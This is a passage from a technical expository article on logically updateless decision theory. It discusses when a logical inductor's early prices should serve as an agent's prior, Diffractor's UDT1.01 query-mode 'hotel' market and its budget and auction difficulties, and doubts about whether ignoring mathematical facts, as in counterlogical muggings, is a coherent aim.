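| n/2 | 500,000 | 2,000 |

With the logarithm, the agent will pay in muggings that use fairly easy digits, but it must make an enormous number of decisions before it can use even the thousandth day's prices. With n/2, it gets mature prices quickly, but those prices may already reflect most of the digits Omega could ask about.

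Logical induction guarantees almost nothing about the quality of prices on day 19. In the algorithm described earlier, only 19 of the listed trading programs have joined by then, and many sentences still have a price of zero. An agent that picks a permanent policy from such prices might pay Omega, but it might equally well adopt another policy for no good reason.

One remedy is to let the early agent postpone the choice. "Think until day 1,000 and then choose a policy" is itself a policy, so the agent could select it early on. But as Demski points out, this requires early beliefs that are at least accurate about how poor they are. An early market has had little time to learn how reliable its prices are, just as it has had little time to learn about digits.

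Choosing too late causes trouble even when the relevant fact is not difficult mathematics. In another of Demski's examples, a creator inspects an agent's code and runs it only if it will plant flowers. The agent dislikes planting flowers, but would rather plant them than never exist. If the early market's prices leave the agent's existence uncertain, the agent chooses to plant. However, designers might reasonably give the deductive process some facts about the agent, or the agent's sensory data, from the start. The prices could then reflect the agent's existence at once, and the agent might never get to choose while its existence is uncertain.

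The early market also has to judge whether a digit is hard. A participant in the discussion of *Two Types of Updatelessness* examined this with programs that search for proofs. The agent can find short proofs, the predictor can find medium ones, and only a long proof settles the coin's outcome. On the losing side, paying costs the agent $100. On the winning side, the agent receives $10,000 if there is a medium proof that it pays whenever the coin is on the losing side. The agent finds a short proof that paying brings a total of $10,000 − $100 = $9,900 over the two sides, so it pays.

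However, the agent pays only because it finds no such proof about refusing. To show that refusing brings nothing, it would have to rule out a medium proof that the coin is on the winning side. If one existed, the statement "if the coin is on the losing side, the agent pays" would follow trivially, and the predictor would reward even an agent that refuses. An agent limited to short proofs can't rule this out, so in effect it does not know that the coin is hard.

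A logical inductor may do better, because it doesn't need certainty. According to one reply, it could guess from experience, or from cryptographic assumptions, that a particular kind of digit is hard to calculate. Otherwise, it should give some weight to the possibility that the predictor already knows the digit. This seems a good answer for familiar kinds of problem, but it again relies on a market that has had enough time to learn.

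Another participant wanted to rely on the agent's uncertainty about how Omega chooses its questions, instead of its early ignorance of mathematics. Suppose Omega asks for $1 because the second prime number is not 4, and claims that it would have paid $100 if it had been. The agent would consider this a fair gamble only on its very earliest days, if at all. But if the agent expects many such offers, and Omega picks its statements by a process that favours the agent half the time, a policy of always paying earns 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 1 = $49.50 per offer on average, even though the agent can immediately see the answer to each question. If Omega searches for false statements, the same policy loses $1 every time.

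This makes some muggings with easy facts reasonable without the agent having to pretend that the facts are uncertain. But it works only if the agent considers its policy for a whole range of offers. An agent that starts with a single offer about a single statement still has to decide which mathematics to take for granted.

Other agents may push the choice towards earlier days. An agent benefits from fixing its policy before a predictor has finished predicting it, since the predictor then has to respond to that policy. If two agents reason this way, each wants to commit before the other. Demski calls the result "a race to make the most uninformed decision". The agents have to choose whole policies, which is harder than choosing single actions, and they have less time to do it.

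Richard Ngo, commenting on Demski's 2017 proposal, suggested adding another level, so that the agent would use day f(f(n)) to decide how to use day f(n), and day f(n) to decide how to use day n. If f is the logarithm, decision 1,000,000 would then start from day 4, when only four trading programs have joined the market. Martín Soto replied that extra levels give more protection against learning too much, but leave the first choice to a less sensible market. How fast f should grow remains an open question.

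Demski would prefer to follow human intuitions about which facts an agent should treat as open. He thinks an AI that treats too many facts as open could hand control to beings that we don't think exist, while one that treats too few as open could miss chances to cooperate with distant agents that reason as it does.

Soto went further and argued that the problem has no general solution. The right day is one when the market has learned enough but not too much, so finding it requires already knowing which facts the agent should learn before choosing its policy. Working that out takes a lot of thought, which may reveal the facts the agent was supposed to leave open. He thought the only alternative was to start with the right prior by luck.

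## Pricing sentences that no trader listed in advance

An agent that has settled on the right early day still needs that day's market to price sentences about the situation its later self is in. Often the market doesn't, because it prices only the sentences that a few traders named. The agent may use the market from day 20 but face its decision a million days later, in circumstances no trader mentioned. *UDT1.01* (Diffractor, 2024), a series of forum posts, describes a market from which the later self can work out what the early price would have been.

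The series aims to develop a version of updateless decision theory (UDT) that a computer with limited resources could run. It grew out of an attempt to help Demski and Soto turn logical updatelessness into a definite algorithm. Diffractor, a pseudonymous author, admits that the attempt did not quite succeed. The series page lists only five of ten planned posts, and the algorithm was to appear in the eighth.

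### What the later self asks

A fully updateless agent compares every policy before it starts, and the opening post of *UDT1.01* shows how much computation this takes. Suppose the agent receives one of two observations at each step and responds with one of two actions. A situation is the list of observations so far, and a policy assigns an action to every situation.

| Steps | Situations | Policies |
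|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 128 |
| 5 | 31 | about 2.1 billion |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 9 × 10³⁰⁷ |

No shortcut works in every environment, because an environment could reward one exact policy and punish all the others.

Diffractor's agent chooses an action only for the situation it is in, but it takes account of how much that action matters to its earlier selves. An earlier self can estimate this without tracing which of its other situations benefit. For example, it may have learned that refusing to reveal secrets usually helps, without knowing on which occasions. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, the fourth post in the series, gives rough formulas for how much this reduces the quantity of numbers to record. In the ten-step problem, recording only how each action affects the agent's current expected utility takes about two thousand numbers, compared with about two million for recording how each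 action in each situation affects every other situation.

The agent still has to decide which earlier self to consult. Diffractor's answer depends on how the action has its effect.

| Effect of the action | Example | Whose beliefs the agent uses |
|---|---|---|
| on the future | an ordinary purchase | its own, now |
| on its own past, through a prediction | a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if he predicts that she will pay him later | those of the past self that expects the action to affect it |
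| on a course of events that did not happen, through a prediction | Omega's coin | those of the latest self that did not know which way things would go |

An agent's later selves know more than its earlier ones, so it should consult the latest self that still has a reason to care about both outcomes of a coin flip. A self that has seen the coin land considers the other outcome irrelevant. A much earlier self would prefer to leave the decision to a better-informed successor that can still make the commitment. The agent could try to consult the self that saw the coin land the other way, but that self had no power to bind it. In mathematics, there may also be no fact about what the agent would have believed if the digits of pi were different.

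In the counterlogical mugging, the agent therefore uses the beliefs of its most recent self that did not know the digit. This gives a definite answer if the agent learns the digit in a single step. But if the price of the favourable parity falls gradually from 50 cents to 5 over many days, it is unclear which self that is, and selves on either side of the 9-cent threshold disagree about whether to pay.

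The agent prefers to let its later selves decide because they will know more. Suppose it expects 5 from each of two actions, and tomorrow it will learn which of them brings 10 and which brings nothing. It gets 5 on average if it chooses today and 10 if it waits. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* claims that, under certain assumptions, a logical inductor comes to favour waiting for this reason. The most doubtful assumption is that committing to an action today is worth no more than the value the agent expects its later self to assign to that action. This assumption can fail against a weak opponent that can see a commitment made today but cannot predict a choice made tomorrow. Diffractor's algorithm adds a correction for cases where the earlier self expects its later self to overlook the value of an early commitment.

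The agent adds its earlier selves' opinions to the ordinary effects of the action, so a large enough unexpected benefit in the present can outweigh those opinions. For example, the agent may break a promise that an earlier self made with a single life at stake if the whole world is now at stake. A strictly updateless agent would make such an exception only if its original policy provided for it.

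### Why an ordinary logical inductor has no answer

The questions for the early market have the form "if I take action A in situation h, how does that change my expected utility now?" The number of questions roughly doubles with each step added to the problem, and a 50-step problem has more than 10¹⁵ situations. The number of traders on day n grows only polynomially in n, and each trader can write only a polynomially long order. If these limits allowed 50³, or 125,000, sentences on day 50, the market would have prices for about one situation in nine billion.

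The market maker finds all the day's prices together, so adding a sentence can change the orders for the sentences already listed, and therefore their prices. This is why the missing prices cannot be obtained by asking for them one at a time.

The budgeter is another obstacle. To limit a trader's losses on sentences that come up only later, it would have to take into account what the trader would have spent on every sentence anyone might ask about.

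Diffractor illustrates the gap with a simpler task, where the market predicts an infinite sequence of bits. By day n, an ordinary logical inductor tends to have reasonable probabilities for a polynomial number of bits at the start of the sequence, and for some distant bits in easily computed positions, such as the 1,000th and the 10,000th. Its probabilities for the remaining bits may be worthless, and a later self may need one of them.

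Holding beliefs in query mode means having a procedure that answers questions when asked, instead of a finished list of answers. For the bit sequence, the procedure can be any program that takes a bit's number and returns a probability. The number 145,253,846 has nine digits, so a program that runs in time proportional to the length of the question has about nine steps to compute a probability for that bit. A program that runs in time proportional to the number itself has about 145 million. Both programs assign probabilities to infinitely many bits without anyone having to list them. As days pass, the market improves the program instead of adding entries to a list.

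Demski and Soto took a different approach to the same difficulty. *Martín Soto CV* mentions new algorithms for logically updateless decision-making from Soto's summer of research with Demski in 2023, and lists a technical report on the subject by Soto, Demski and Alex Appel, with a paper to follow. Demski's earlier proposal, policy selection, uses the early market only to compare whole programs, so it needs no price for the later situation. The result then depends on how well the chosen program handles a situation that the early market never priced. With query mode, the later self can ask the early market to price the situation itself.

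### How long the earlier self may think

Letting an early self answer new questions risks what Diffractor calls computation smuggling. If the early self gets more thinking time for longer questions, it may use that time to learn the facts it was supposed to leave open. An early self that could run for a trillion steps when asked about the trillionth digit of pi might calculate the digit, and the agent would then refuse to pay Omega.

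The early self needs at least enough extra time to read the question. Diffractor allows only time proportional to the question's length. The trillionth digit's position number has 13 digits, so counting one step per digit gives the following allowances.

| Time allowed | Steps for the trillionth digit |
|---|---|
| proportional to the length | 13 |
| proportional to the length squared | 169 |
| proportional to the length cubed | 2,197 |
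| proportional to the number itself | 1,000,000,000,000 |

Known methods need at least about a trillion steps to reach this digit, so the early self learns nothing about it in thirteen. It considers odd and even about equally likely, and the agent pays. For the quadrillionth digit, the allowance is only three steps larger. The third digit is different because the early self already knows it or can find it at once. It therefore gives the other parity no weight, and the agent keeps its $10. The resulting boundary between open and settled mathematics roughly matches intuition.

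As the table shows, the exact allowance hardly matters for pi. Even the cube of the length is too little time to compute the digit, and only allowances that grow with the number itself pose a danger. Diffractor chose the linear allowance because it would be unfair to expect good decisions from an agent with too little time to understand the problem. Someone who needs a day to understand a situation could reasonably take a week to respond, but ten seconds would be too short a limit and a hundred years far too long.

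The rule also handles easy questions about large numbers. Suppose Omega bases the mugging on whether 206,892,346 is even. The last digit shows that it is, so the early self knows the answer as soon as it reads the question. The agent therefore refuses to pay, even though it is updateless about pi.

Short thinking times also help when a powerful agent deals with a weak one. The weak agent may cooperate only if it can follow the powerful agent's reasoning. If the powerful agent uses its full ability, it can simulate the weak one, see that the weak one will defect, and defect as well. If it decides using its early, simple beliefs instead, the weak agent can check the reasoning and both may cooperate.

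Under this rule, the agent's response also depends on how Omega words the question. Omega could specify the billionth digit by counting "one plus one plus one" up to a billion, which would take nearly 32 years at one number a second. The early self would then have about as long to think, which is enough to calculate the digit, and the agent would refuse. Diffractor considers this an advantage because a designer who wants to allow more thinking can pad the questions without changing the rule. But the digit is equally uncertain at the outset under both wordings, so a designer who wants a consistent policy must also decide how the agent writes its questions.

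Even if Omega is perfectly honest, the value of paying depends on the early probability, so trust matters but can't replace that probability. One reader of the series thought the amount of computation was beside the point, and that the agent should ask whether it trusts Omega not to have calculated the digit before making the offer, and whether Omega would really have paid.

### A hotel with a floor for every length

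The simplest way to put a market into query mode would be to redefine a trader as a program that takes a sentence φ and a day n and outputs an order for φ alone, rather than a list of orders for the day. Its running time could be polynomial in n, plus a term proportional to the length of φ. This fails because the trader can bet on infinitely many sentences every day, and checking its budget would require adding up all those bets. And if every price may depend on every other, the market maker has to solve for infinitely many prices at once, which no program can do in general.

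Diffractor's remedy is to restrict which prices a trader may look at. Imagine a hotel with infinitely many floors, where every sentence of length n has a room on floor n. A language with finitely many symbols has only finitely many sentences of each length, so each floor has finitely many rooms. Each day, traders start at the ground floor with money from the bank and work their way up. They follow three rules:

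- When a trader bets on a sentence on floor n, its order may depend only on the prices of sentences on floor n or below, from that day or earlier days.
- It can spend no more on a floor than it carried up from the floor below plus what it left there the day before.
- It leaves some of its remaining money on the floor for the next day and carries the rest up.

Suppose the later self wants a price on floor 3 for day 2. That price can depend only on floors 1 to 3 on days 1 and 2, so the market has to solve six finite problems, starting with the lowest floor on the earliest day. Each problem has prices that satisfy the market maker's condition, by the same argument as in an ordinary logical inductor.

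The budget works the same way. Suppose a trader enters with $1, spends 20 cents on the ground floor, leaves 30 cents there, and carries 50 cents up. If it had left nothing on the next floor the day before, it can bet at most those 50 cents there. If it spends them all, it makes no bets on longer sentences that day. One can check its spending on any floor without knowing its plans for the floors above.

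When a sentence is proven, the bank calculates how many shares of it the trader had bought and pays the trader on the ground floor the next day. A trader can therefore move money back to the ground floor by buying shares of a long but obvious truth. If it buys five shares for $5, the bank returns the $5 once the deductive process reaches the sentence.

The traders' programs and the rules already determine the day-10 prices on the upper floors, so nobody has to calculate them that day. If a question about floor 60 comes up, a later self can calculate its day-10 price then. That price is still an early belief because it uses no information from after day 10.

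Diffractor's time limit applies to each trader, not to the market that combines their orders, so extra computation may still get in. Sentences on the same floor can depend on one another's prices, and the number of sentences on a floor can grow exponentially with their length. A trader could tie the price of a sentence about step 5,001 of some calculation to the price of the sentence about step 5,000, and do the same for a trillion steps, since numbers up to a trillion need only 13 digits. If the trader had enough money to enforce these relations, solving for the prices on one floor might amount to performing the whole calculation. The early market could then price sentences about the trillionth digit of pi correctly although no single trader had time to calculate it, and the hotel's rules do not obviously prevent this.

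### The general structure

The hotel is one example of what Diffractor calls a dependency structure. The general version sorts all pairs of a sentence and a day into bundles and specifies which bundles may use prices from which others. Formally, it consists of a countably infinite, partially ordered set P and a function c that assigns each pair to an element of P. A trader's order for φ on day n may use the price of ψ on day m whenever

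c(ψ, m) ≤ c(φ, n).

In the hotel, c(φ, n) is the pair (length of φ, n), and one pair is at or below another if neither of its numbers is larger. The order is only partial because some bundles can't be compared. For example, floor 2 on day 5 and floor 5 on day 2 can't use each other's prices, because the first is on a later day and the second is on a higher floor.

A dependency structure must meet five conditions.

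| Condition | In the hotel |
|---|---|
| Only finitely many bundles lie at or below any given bundle | floor 3 on day 2 depends on six floor-and-day pairs, itself included |
| Every bundle has another one above it | there is always a higher floor |
| Every bundle contains at least one sentence and only finitely many | each length in use has finitely many sentences |
| No price depends on a price from a later day | traders can't look ahead |
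| Each day has a lowest bundle | the ground floor |

The finiteness conditions matter most, because they ensure that each price depends on only finitely many others, which the market can calculate in order. There is always a bundle above for money to move to, and the bank can pay out at the lowest bundle.

A trader in this setting consists of two programs, one that writes its orders and one that allocates its leftover money. Money can move from a bundle to any bundle directly above it, meaning that no other bundle lies between the two. In the hotel, the bundles directly above floor 3 on day 2 are floor 4 on day 2 and floor 3 on day 3, so the trader can only carry money up one floor or leave it overnight. Diffractor sketches a proof that every bundle in a dependency structure has at least one bundle directly above it.

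These arguments show that one can calculate the prices and enforce the budgets, but not that the prices are good. Garrabrant and colleagues derived the accuracy of ordinary logical inductors from the fact that no efficient trader can exploit the market, and many of those derivations use traders that are allowed to look at any price.

### A trade that the hotel forbids

An agent's expected utility today should equal its expectation of its later estimate. Suppose a share in its utility costs 40 cents today, but the market's other prices imply an average price of 60 cents next week. In an ordinary market, a trader can buy the share for 40 cents and make a set of conditional bets that bring in 60 cents now and commit it to giving up one share later, keeping 20 cents whatever happens. A logical inductor therefore cannot leave such a gap open forever.

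The rule forbids this trade because an order for a sentence can't depend on the prices of longer sentences. Sentences about the market's beliefs next week are longer than sentences about utility itself, and the trader needs their prices to tell that the 40-cent share is cheap. Waiting a day doesn't help, because the rule also forbids using yesterday's prices for longer sentences.

A dependency structure can merge the lowest floors into one, so that all sentences up to some maximum length can depend on one another. This permits the trade for those sentences. However, the maximum length must be finite, or the market would again have to solve for infinitely many prices. With longer sentences, an agent may expect a bad outcome in general, then realise when asked about a particular scenario that things will probably go well, and have no way to correct its general estimate.

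This is a problem for Diffractor's decision theory as well as for the market. Diffractor had argued that an agent would want to rewrite itself to follow the UDT1.01 formula, because a trader could make a guaranteed profit if the agent's estimates disagreed with the formula. But that trader has to look at complicated later estimates before it bets on a simple present one, which the hotel does not allow. This argument for UDT1.01 therefore fails in the market that can answer the questions the later self asks when it runs the algorithm, and Diffractor had not found a way around this.

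### Large claims backed by small bets

Diffractor's algorithm uses influence measures, which represent how much an earlier self thinks a choice in some other situation affects it. The agent gives weight to an earlier self's wishes only to the extent that the earlier self claims to be affected. If the earlier self claims that choices in only a few situations affect it, the agent makes most of its choices by their ordinary effects and occasionally keeps a promise. If it claims that choices in almost every situation affect it greatly, the later agent keeps obeying opinions it formed early on. According to Diffractor, such broad claims tend to lock in terrible decisions permanently.

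A market does little to prevent them, because a price doesn't show how much money was bet to set it. If nobody else is betting on a sentence, a trader can set its price with a thousandth of a cent. With $1, it could do this in 100,000 situations, each time setting prices that imply the agent's choice matters a great deal to the earlier self. If it is wrong, it loses only what it bet. Other traders could profit by correcting the prices, as they would in an ordinary market, but their money is also limited and has to cover an enormous number of situations.

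Diffractor proposes to fix this with an auction in which traders pay for claims in proportion to their size. If a trader has to put down 50 cents to claim an influence worth 50 cents, its $1 is enough for two such claims a day. The auction refunds losing bids only the next day, so the trader can't use the same money to claim that every situation is important. Oesterheld and colleagues' auction for actions relies on a similar effect.

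In the auction for actions, the actual reward shows whether a claim was right. The auction for influence may lack this check, because influence on an earlier self, or on a course of events that never happened, may produce no reward that anyone can measure afterwards. Diffractor describes the details of the auction as tricky and unsolved, though probably not impossible. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* also acknowledges that the query-mode market was not quite enough to connect a logical inductor to the algorithm.

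### Money lost on the way up

Suppose a trader climbs the hotel looking for pricing mistakes and finds every price reasonable. It never buys a share and carries all its money up with it. The bank can check only finitely many floors, so it can't rule out that the trader wasted the money on bad bets higher up, and it treats the money as lost. To keep its money, the trader has to leave some of it behind as it climbs, or spend it on shares that will pay out.

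How much of its money a trader leaves on each floor determines how far its influence reaches. Consider a trader that enters with $1, makes no bets, and leaves half of its money on every floor. On its first day, it arrives at floor n with 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾ dollars, which is 0.78 cents on floor 8. A rival with one cent can carry all of it to floor 8 and outbid the trader there. If the rival then also leaves half on each floor, it has 28 per cent more money than the trader on every higher floor. It could set the prices of all longer sentences to absurd values, although the first trader started with a hundred times as much money.

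The trader can reach further by leaving smaller fractions of its money behind, but if the fractions shrink too fast, some of the money is never left anywhere. The table compares three plans for the same dollar.

| Fraction left on floors 1, 2, 3, … | Money on arrival at floor 8 | First floor reached with less than 1 cent | Money never left on any floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½, ½, ½, … | 0.78 cents | 8 | none |
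| ½, ⅓, ¼, … | 12.5 cents | 101 | none |
| ¼, 1/9, 1/16, … | 56.25 cents | never | 50 cents |

With the second plan, the trader reaches floor n with 1/n dollars, so it holds off the one-cent rival until floor 101 and then has the same problem. The third plan keeps more than 50 cents available on every floor, which is always enough to hold off the rival, but half the trader's money is gone by the next day. No program can determine for every plan whether it loses money in this way, so the market can't simply ban the plans that do.

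Every plan that allocates all of a trader's money has the same difficulty. For any sum, however small, there is a point beyond which the trader has less than that sum to spend. A more patient rival can save that sum until after this point and control the prices of infinitely many sentences. Cleverer bets cannot avoid this, because the argument relies only on the fact that shares of a finite total must shrink towards zero.

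A trader could instead set itself a very distant limit and recover its money there. In Diffractor's example, a trader active on day m climbs to the floor given by the Ackermann function of m, which grows faster than any tower of powers of fixed height. It corrects wrong prices on the way, then puts its remaining money into a long but obvious truth at the top. The bank returns the money when the deductive process reaches a sentence of that length, and until then the trader has nothing to bet. Even if it used the far slower function 2ᵐ and started on day 2, it would next be active on days 4, 16 and 65,536, and then on a day whose number has 19,729 digits. The trader can therefore keep prices sensible extremely far up, but only on very few days.

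A day's prices can serve as an agent's prior only if they are sensible on that day, so a guarantee that covers only a vanishing fraction of days is of little use. Diffractor is almost certain that, for any constant c, the market should price sentences of length up to c × n well on sufficiently late days n. Diffractor also thinks the limit can be any polynomial in n, such as n² or n³, but gives this result from memory. The posts contain no proof of either bound. Beyond polynomial lengths, there is a trade-off between the length up to which prices are sensible and the number of days on which they are, but Diffractor no longer remembered the exact theorem describing it.

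If these bounds are right, they cover exponentially many sentences, because the limit on length is c × n and the number of sentences grows exponentially with length. A list of 50 yes-or-no observations is 50 symbols long, and there are more than 10¹⁵ such lists. The market could therefore give sensible prices to sentences about most situations within a reasonable planning horizon, and that horizon would move ahead faster than the days pass. But like the other guarantees of logical induction, these bounds hold only in the long run, so the agent can't use them to determine whether day 20 is late enough.

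Diffractor concludes that the agent has to plan for its early beliefs to be worthless on questions beyond the horizon, and suspects, without a proof, that almost any method of giving early markets opinions about everything that might come up later would face the same obstacles. As a safeguard, Diffractor proposes making influence measures shrink for distant situations. An early self would then have poor beliefs about a remote situation but would also claim that nothing done there affects it, so the later self could ignore that early self and consult a more recent one. The more recent self has better prices, but in a counterlogical mugging it may already know the digit, in which case the agent refuses to pay.

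## Whether ignoring logical facts is a coherent aim

The proposals for a logically updateless agent all have it consult an earlier state of ignorance, such as a logical inductor's prices on an early day or a version of itself that can think for only a few steps. An agent that pays Omega because of this ignorance does so for the sake of a case in which a digit has a value it could never have had. Some researchers therefore doubt that ignoring mathematical facts is a coherent aim.

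### A prior that contains no theorems

The doubts grew out of work on universal inductors, the logical inductors that are given no theorems and learn only through conditioning. A universal inductor is a computable sequence of distributions P₁, P₂, P₃, … over infinite strings of 0s and 1s, where Pₙ(σ) is the probability on day n that the string begins with the finite string σ. If "the kth bit is 1" counts as a basic sentence, each distribution also gives a price for every combination of such sentences. These prices must not be exploitable by any efficient trader.

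The bits have no built-in meaning. To reason about arithmetic, we let each bit stand for a sentence of arithmetic and condition Pₙ on the theorems proven by day n. Conditioning preserves the logical induction criterion, so the result is a logical inductor for arithmetic. Assigning the bits to sentences of set theory instead gives a logical inductor for set theory. It seems, then, that an updateless agent could return to its original ignorance by using the unconditioned distribution.

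As the days pass, the distributions converge to a limit P∞, which gives positive probability to every infinite sequence that a program can print. The original account left open whether the limits P∞ and P′∞ of any two universal inductors agree to within a constant factor, so that P′∞(σ) > ε · P∞(σ) for some fixed ε > 0 and every σ. Without this guarantee, two designers could follow the same definition and end up with very different priors.

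The binary expansion of pi is one of the sequences that a program can print. Let a be the probability that P∞ gives to the whole expansion, and aₙ the probability of its first n bits. As n grows, aₙ falls towards a, because every other sequence departs from pi at some point. Given the first n bits, the probability that all the later bits match pi is therefore a/aₙ, which approaches 1. Suppose that a is 0.001, and that the sequences that match pi for at least a thousand bits before departing from it have a combined probability of 0.00001. Given the first thousand bits, the probability that all the rest match pi is then 0.001/0.00101, or about 99 per cent, and any single later bit, even one a trillion places further on, is at least that likely to match.

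Now let Omega base a mugging on a very distant bit. If the bit is 1, Omega gives the agent $2, provided that the agent would have paid had the bit been 0. If the bit is 0, Omega asks for $1. With a probability p for 1, the policy of paying is worth

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 dollars.

| True bit | Inductor's p | Value of paying | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | close to 1 | about +$2 | pay if asked |
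| 0 | close to 0 | about −$1 | refuse |

The agent refuses to pay exactly when paying would help only in an impossible world. When the bit is 1, it adopts a policy of paying because it is almost sure that Omega will never ask.

One objection is that the mugging was meant to use a bit that the agent can't calculate in advance. This is fair for any particular day, since an inductor with limited time can't predict a bit that is too hard for its traders. But the argument concerns the limit, which was supposed to provide a prior that didn't depend on how long the agent had been thinking. *A Failed Attempt at Updatelessness Using Universal Inductors* concludes that universal induction models uncertainty about which theory holds, which is different from uncertainty about the results of computations. One reader still saw some value in the older approach, because being unsure what a halting oracle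 (an imaginary device that reports whether any given program ever stops) would report may be a useful analogy for being unsure about a very long calculation.

### The missing world where the digit differs

If the bit is 1, Omega has to work out what the agent would do if the bit were 0, which means deciding which of the agent's calculations to change. If Omega changes none of them and just tells the agent that the bit is 0, the agent would still calculate a 1. It might then recognise that the situation is hypothetical and pay at no real cost. But in a world where the bit really was 0, the agent's calculation would presumably give 0 as well.

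To change one digit of pi consistently in a logical inductor, Omega would have to change everything connected with that digit, then everything connected with those things, with no natural place to stop before it had altered all of mathematics. Traders can depend on the digit in many ways. Some calculate pi with well-known methods, and others use methods that nobody has invented yet. Some work on encrypted numbers or estimate the digits by random sampling. A trader may check its work repeatedly and report an error if anyone has altered a bit. One group of traders could even bet on an obscure sentence so that its price encodes digits of pi, which another trader then reads from the price.

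A simpler case shows the same difficulty. Suppose an agent chooses its policy with an algorithm that factorises matrices in a standard way. The question "What would the algorithm output if matrices had no such factorisation?" has no sensible answer, because too much else about matrices would have to change.

Omega could instead change only the calculations of pi that it can find. Its prediction would then depend on how the agent happens to think. For example, inductors A and B might both know that the bit is 1, but most of the money in A belongs to traders whose calculations Omega can't recognise, while most of the money in B belongs to traders with ordinary methods.

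| | Belief after Omega's changes | Predicted response | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inductor A | the bit is probably 1 | pays | $2 |
| Inductor B | the bit is probably 0 | refuses | $0 |

The two agents have the same beliefs and would make the same real choices, but only A gets the money. This makes the problem look unfair, since no improvement in B's decisions would help. An agent that knew in advance how Omega makes its changes could adopt a rule of paying only when its beliefs showed signs of tampering. This works only if Omega simulates the agent after it adopts the rule. If Omega starts the simulation earlier, the altered agent sees a 0 before the game begins and makes itself refuse.

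This argument is convincing if Omega already knows the digit when it makes its prediction, but less so if it doesn't, as one reply showed with a game that requires no tampering. At first, nobody has enough computing time to learn anything about the parity of a certain digit. Omega sets r to its estimate of the probability that the agent will later pay $1 if the digit turns out to be odd. Later, everyone can calculate the digit. If it is even, Omega pays the agent $10 with probability r. If it is odd, the agent can choose to pay Omega $1.

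An agent that Omega knows will pay expects ½ × 10 − ½ × 1 = $4.50 at the start, and one that Omega knows will refuse expects $0. Omega doesn't need to be a good predictor. If it sets r at 60 per cent for agents that will pay and 40 per cent for those that won't, those that will pay expect $2.50 and the others expect $2. In this game, Omega doesn't know the digit yet, and its estimate is an ordinary conditional probability. So the mugging is coherent, although a "world where the digit is different" may not be.

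### When it pays to learn first

An updateless agent still has to decide which facts to learn before it chooses a policy. Suppose a fair coin sets an auxiliary bit, and a second bit then matches it with 75 per cent probability. Omega plays the $2 and $1 game on the second bit, and the agent may look at the auxiliary bit first.

Paying regardless of the auxiliary bit has an expected value of 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.50. Paying is worth 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 1 = $1.25 if the bit is 1, and 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 1 = −$0.25 if it is 0. An agent that looks at the bit and pays only when it is 1 therefore expects 0.5 × 1.25 = $0.625, which is $0.125 more than it expects from always paying.

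This depends on what Omega holds fixed. The calculation assumes that when Omega imagines the second bit as 0, it leaves the auxiliary bit as it really was. Omega might instead always imagine both bits as 0.

| Policy | Omega keeps the real auxiliary bit | Omega always imagines it as 0 |
|---|---|---|
| always pay | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| pay only if the auxiliary bit is 1 | $0.625 | −$0.125 |
| pay only if the auxiliary bit is 0 | −$0.125 | $0.625 |
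| never pay | $0 | $0 |

In the last column, an agent that updates on the auxiliary bit before it chooses always refuses to pay. If it sees a 1, paying can't affect Omega's prediction. If it sees a 0, paying loses 25 cents on average in the cases it still considers possible. It therefore earns nothing, while an agent that chose its policy beforehand could earn $0.625.

The general result is the usual theorem that free information never hurts, applied to policies instead of acts. Let x be the information, π a policy for everything that remains open, and V(π, x) the expected reward. Then

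Σ P(x) · max V(π, x) ≥ max Σ P(x) · V(π, x),

where each sum runs over x and each maximum over π. An agent that learns x can choose the best policy for each case, while one that doesn't must use the same policy in all of them. The condition is that V(π, x) depends only on what the agent would do given the actual x. Omega must never reward the agent for what it would have done had x been different.

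For mathematics, this suggests that an agent should learn every fact that Omega's supposition leaves unchanged, and choose a policy only for the rest. But the proof uses classical probability, so it doesn't strictly apply to a logical inductor. It also requires the agent to know which facts Omega leaves unchanged, and there may be no clear answer if Omega's changes are arbitrary.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, reach nearly the same condition starting from updatelessness. They consider two versions of an example in which Omega uses a coin whose bias is equally likely to have any value, and shows the agent some practice flips before the real one. On heads, Omega asks for $10, and on tails it may pay $100.

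In Version A, Omega asks what the agent would do after the flips it actually saw. If h is the probability of heads given those flips, paying is worth 100(1 − h) − 10h, so the agent should pay if h is below 10/11. With this prior, h is exactly 10/11 after nine heads in a row, so the agent should refuse to pay after a tenth.

In Version B, Omega pays with a probability equal to the agent's total chance of paying over all the flips it might have seen. The agent should therefore pay even after ten heads. If that sequence has probability s, paying after it raises the chance of the reward by s, which is worth 0.5 × 100 × s = 50s dollars and costs at most 10s dollars. So the updateless agent learns from the flips exactly when Omega's prediction takes them into account.

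Demski and colleagues would like an agent to treat mathematical evidence the same way, and to act as if it had updated whenever that helps. In general, an updateless agent can respond to an observation as an ordinary agent would, as long as its response hardly affects how likely the other observations are or how well it does after them. But Demski and colleagues haven't found a way to guarantee this for mathematics, partly because it isn't obvious what counts as an observation when an agent is only thinking.

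### Commitments that pay under any prior

Some of an agent's reasons to ignore calculations have nothing to do with impossible worlds. *Two Types of Updatelessness* separates the cases by who benefits. In an all-upside case, the agent does better in the situation it is in. In a mixed-upside case, the benefit goes to other possible selves, which the agent no longer believes in.

The standard example in which ignoring a logical fact has only upside is a game where a predictor with less computing power than the agent decides whether to fill a box. If a full box holds $10,000, an agent that works out the prediction and also takes the visible $1,000 finds the box empty, while an agent that reliably ignores the calculation gets $10,000. The second agent does better whatever its early beliefs about mathematics were. In a counterlogical mugging, by contrast, the prior determines whether paying has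 positive or negative value.

Cooperation with a weaker agent that has to check the stronger one's reasoning is often of the first kind. The stronger agent can know any amount of mathematics, as long as the knowledge doesn't change what it does. Many practical reasons for logical updatelessness seem to be of this kind, where the agent wants to influence a computation that someone else is running.

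One participant objected that the gains go to different possible selves in both cases. The participant argued that the cases differ because an agent facing a weak predictor can make its present situation impossible by choosing differently, while an agent that Omega asks for money exists whatever it does. Demski agreed and distinguished all-upside commitments, which rule out some possibilities in a way that is certainly an improvement, from mixed-upside commitments, which are gambles.

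Demski thought that the two kinds might need separate mechanisms, with firm guarantees for the first and a compromise for the second. An earlier proposal, asymptotic decision theory, handled only all-upside cases, and policy selection handles some cases of each kind. He later reported that he had not yet made significant progress using the distinction, and that he didn't know how to make the all-upside approach fit well with logical induction.

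### What reflective consistency requires

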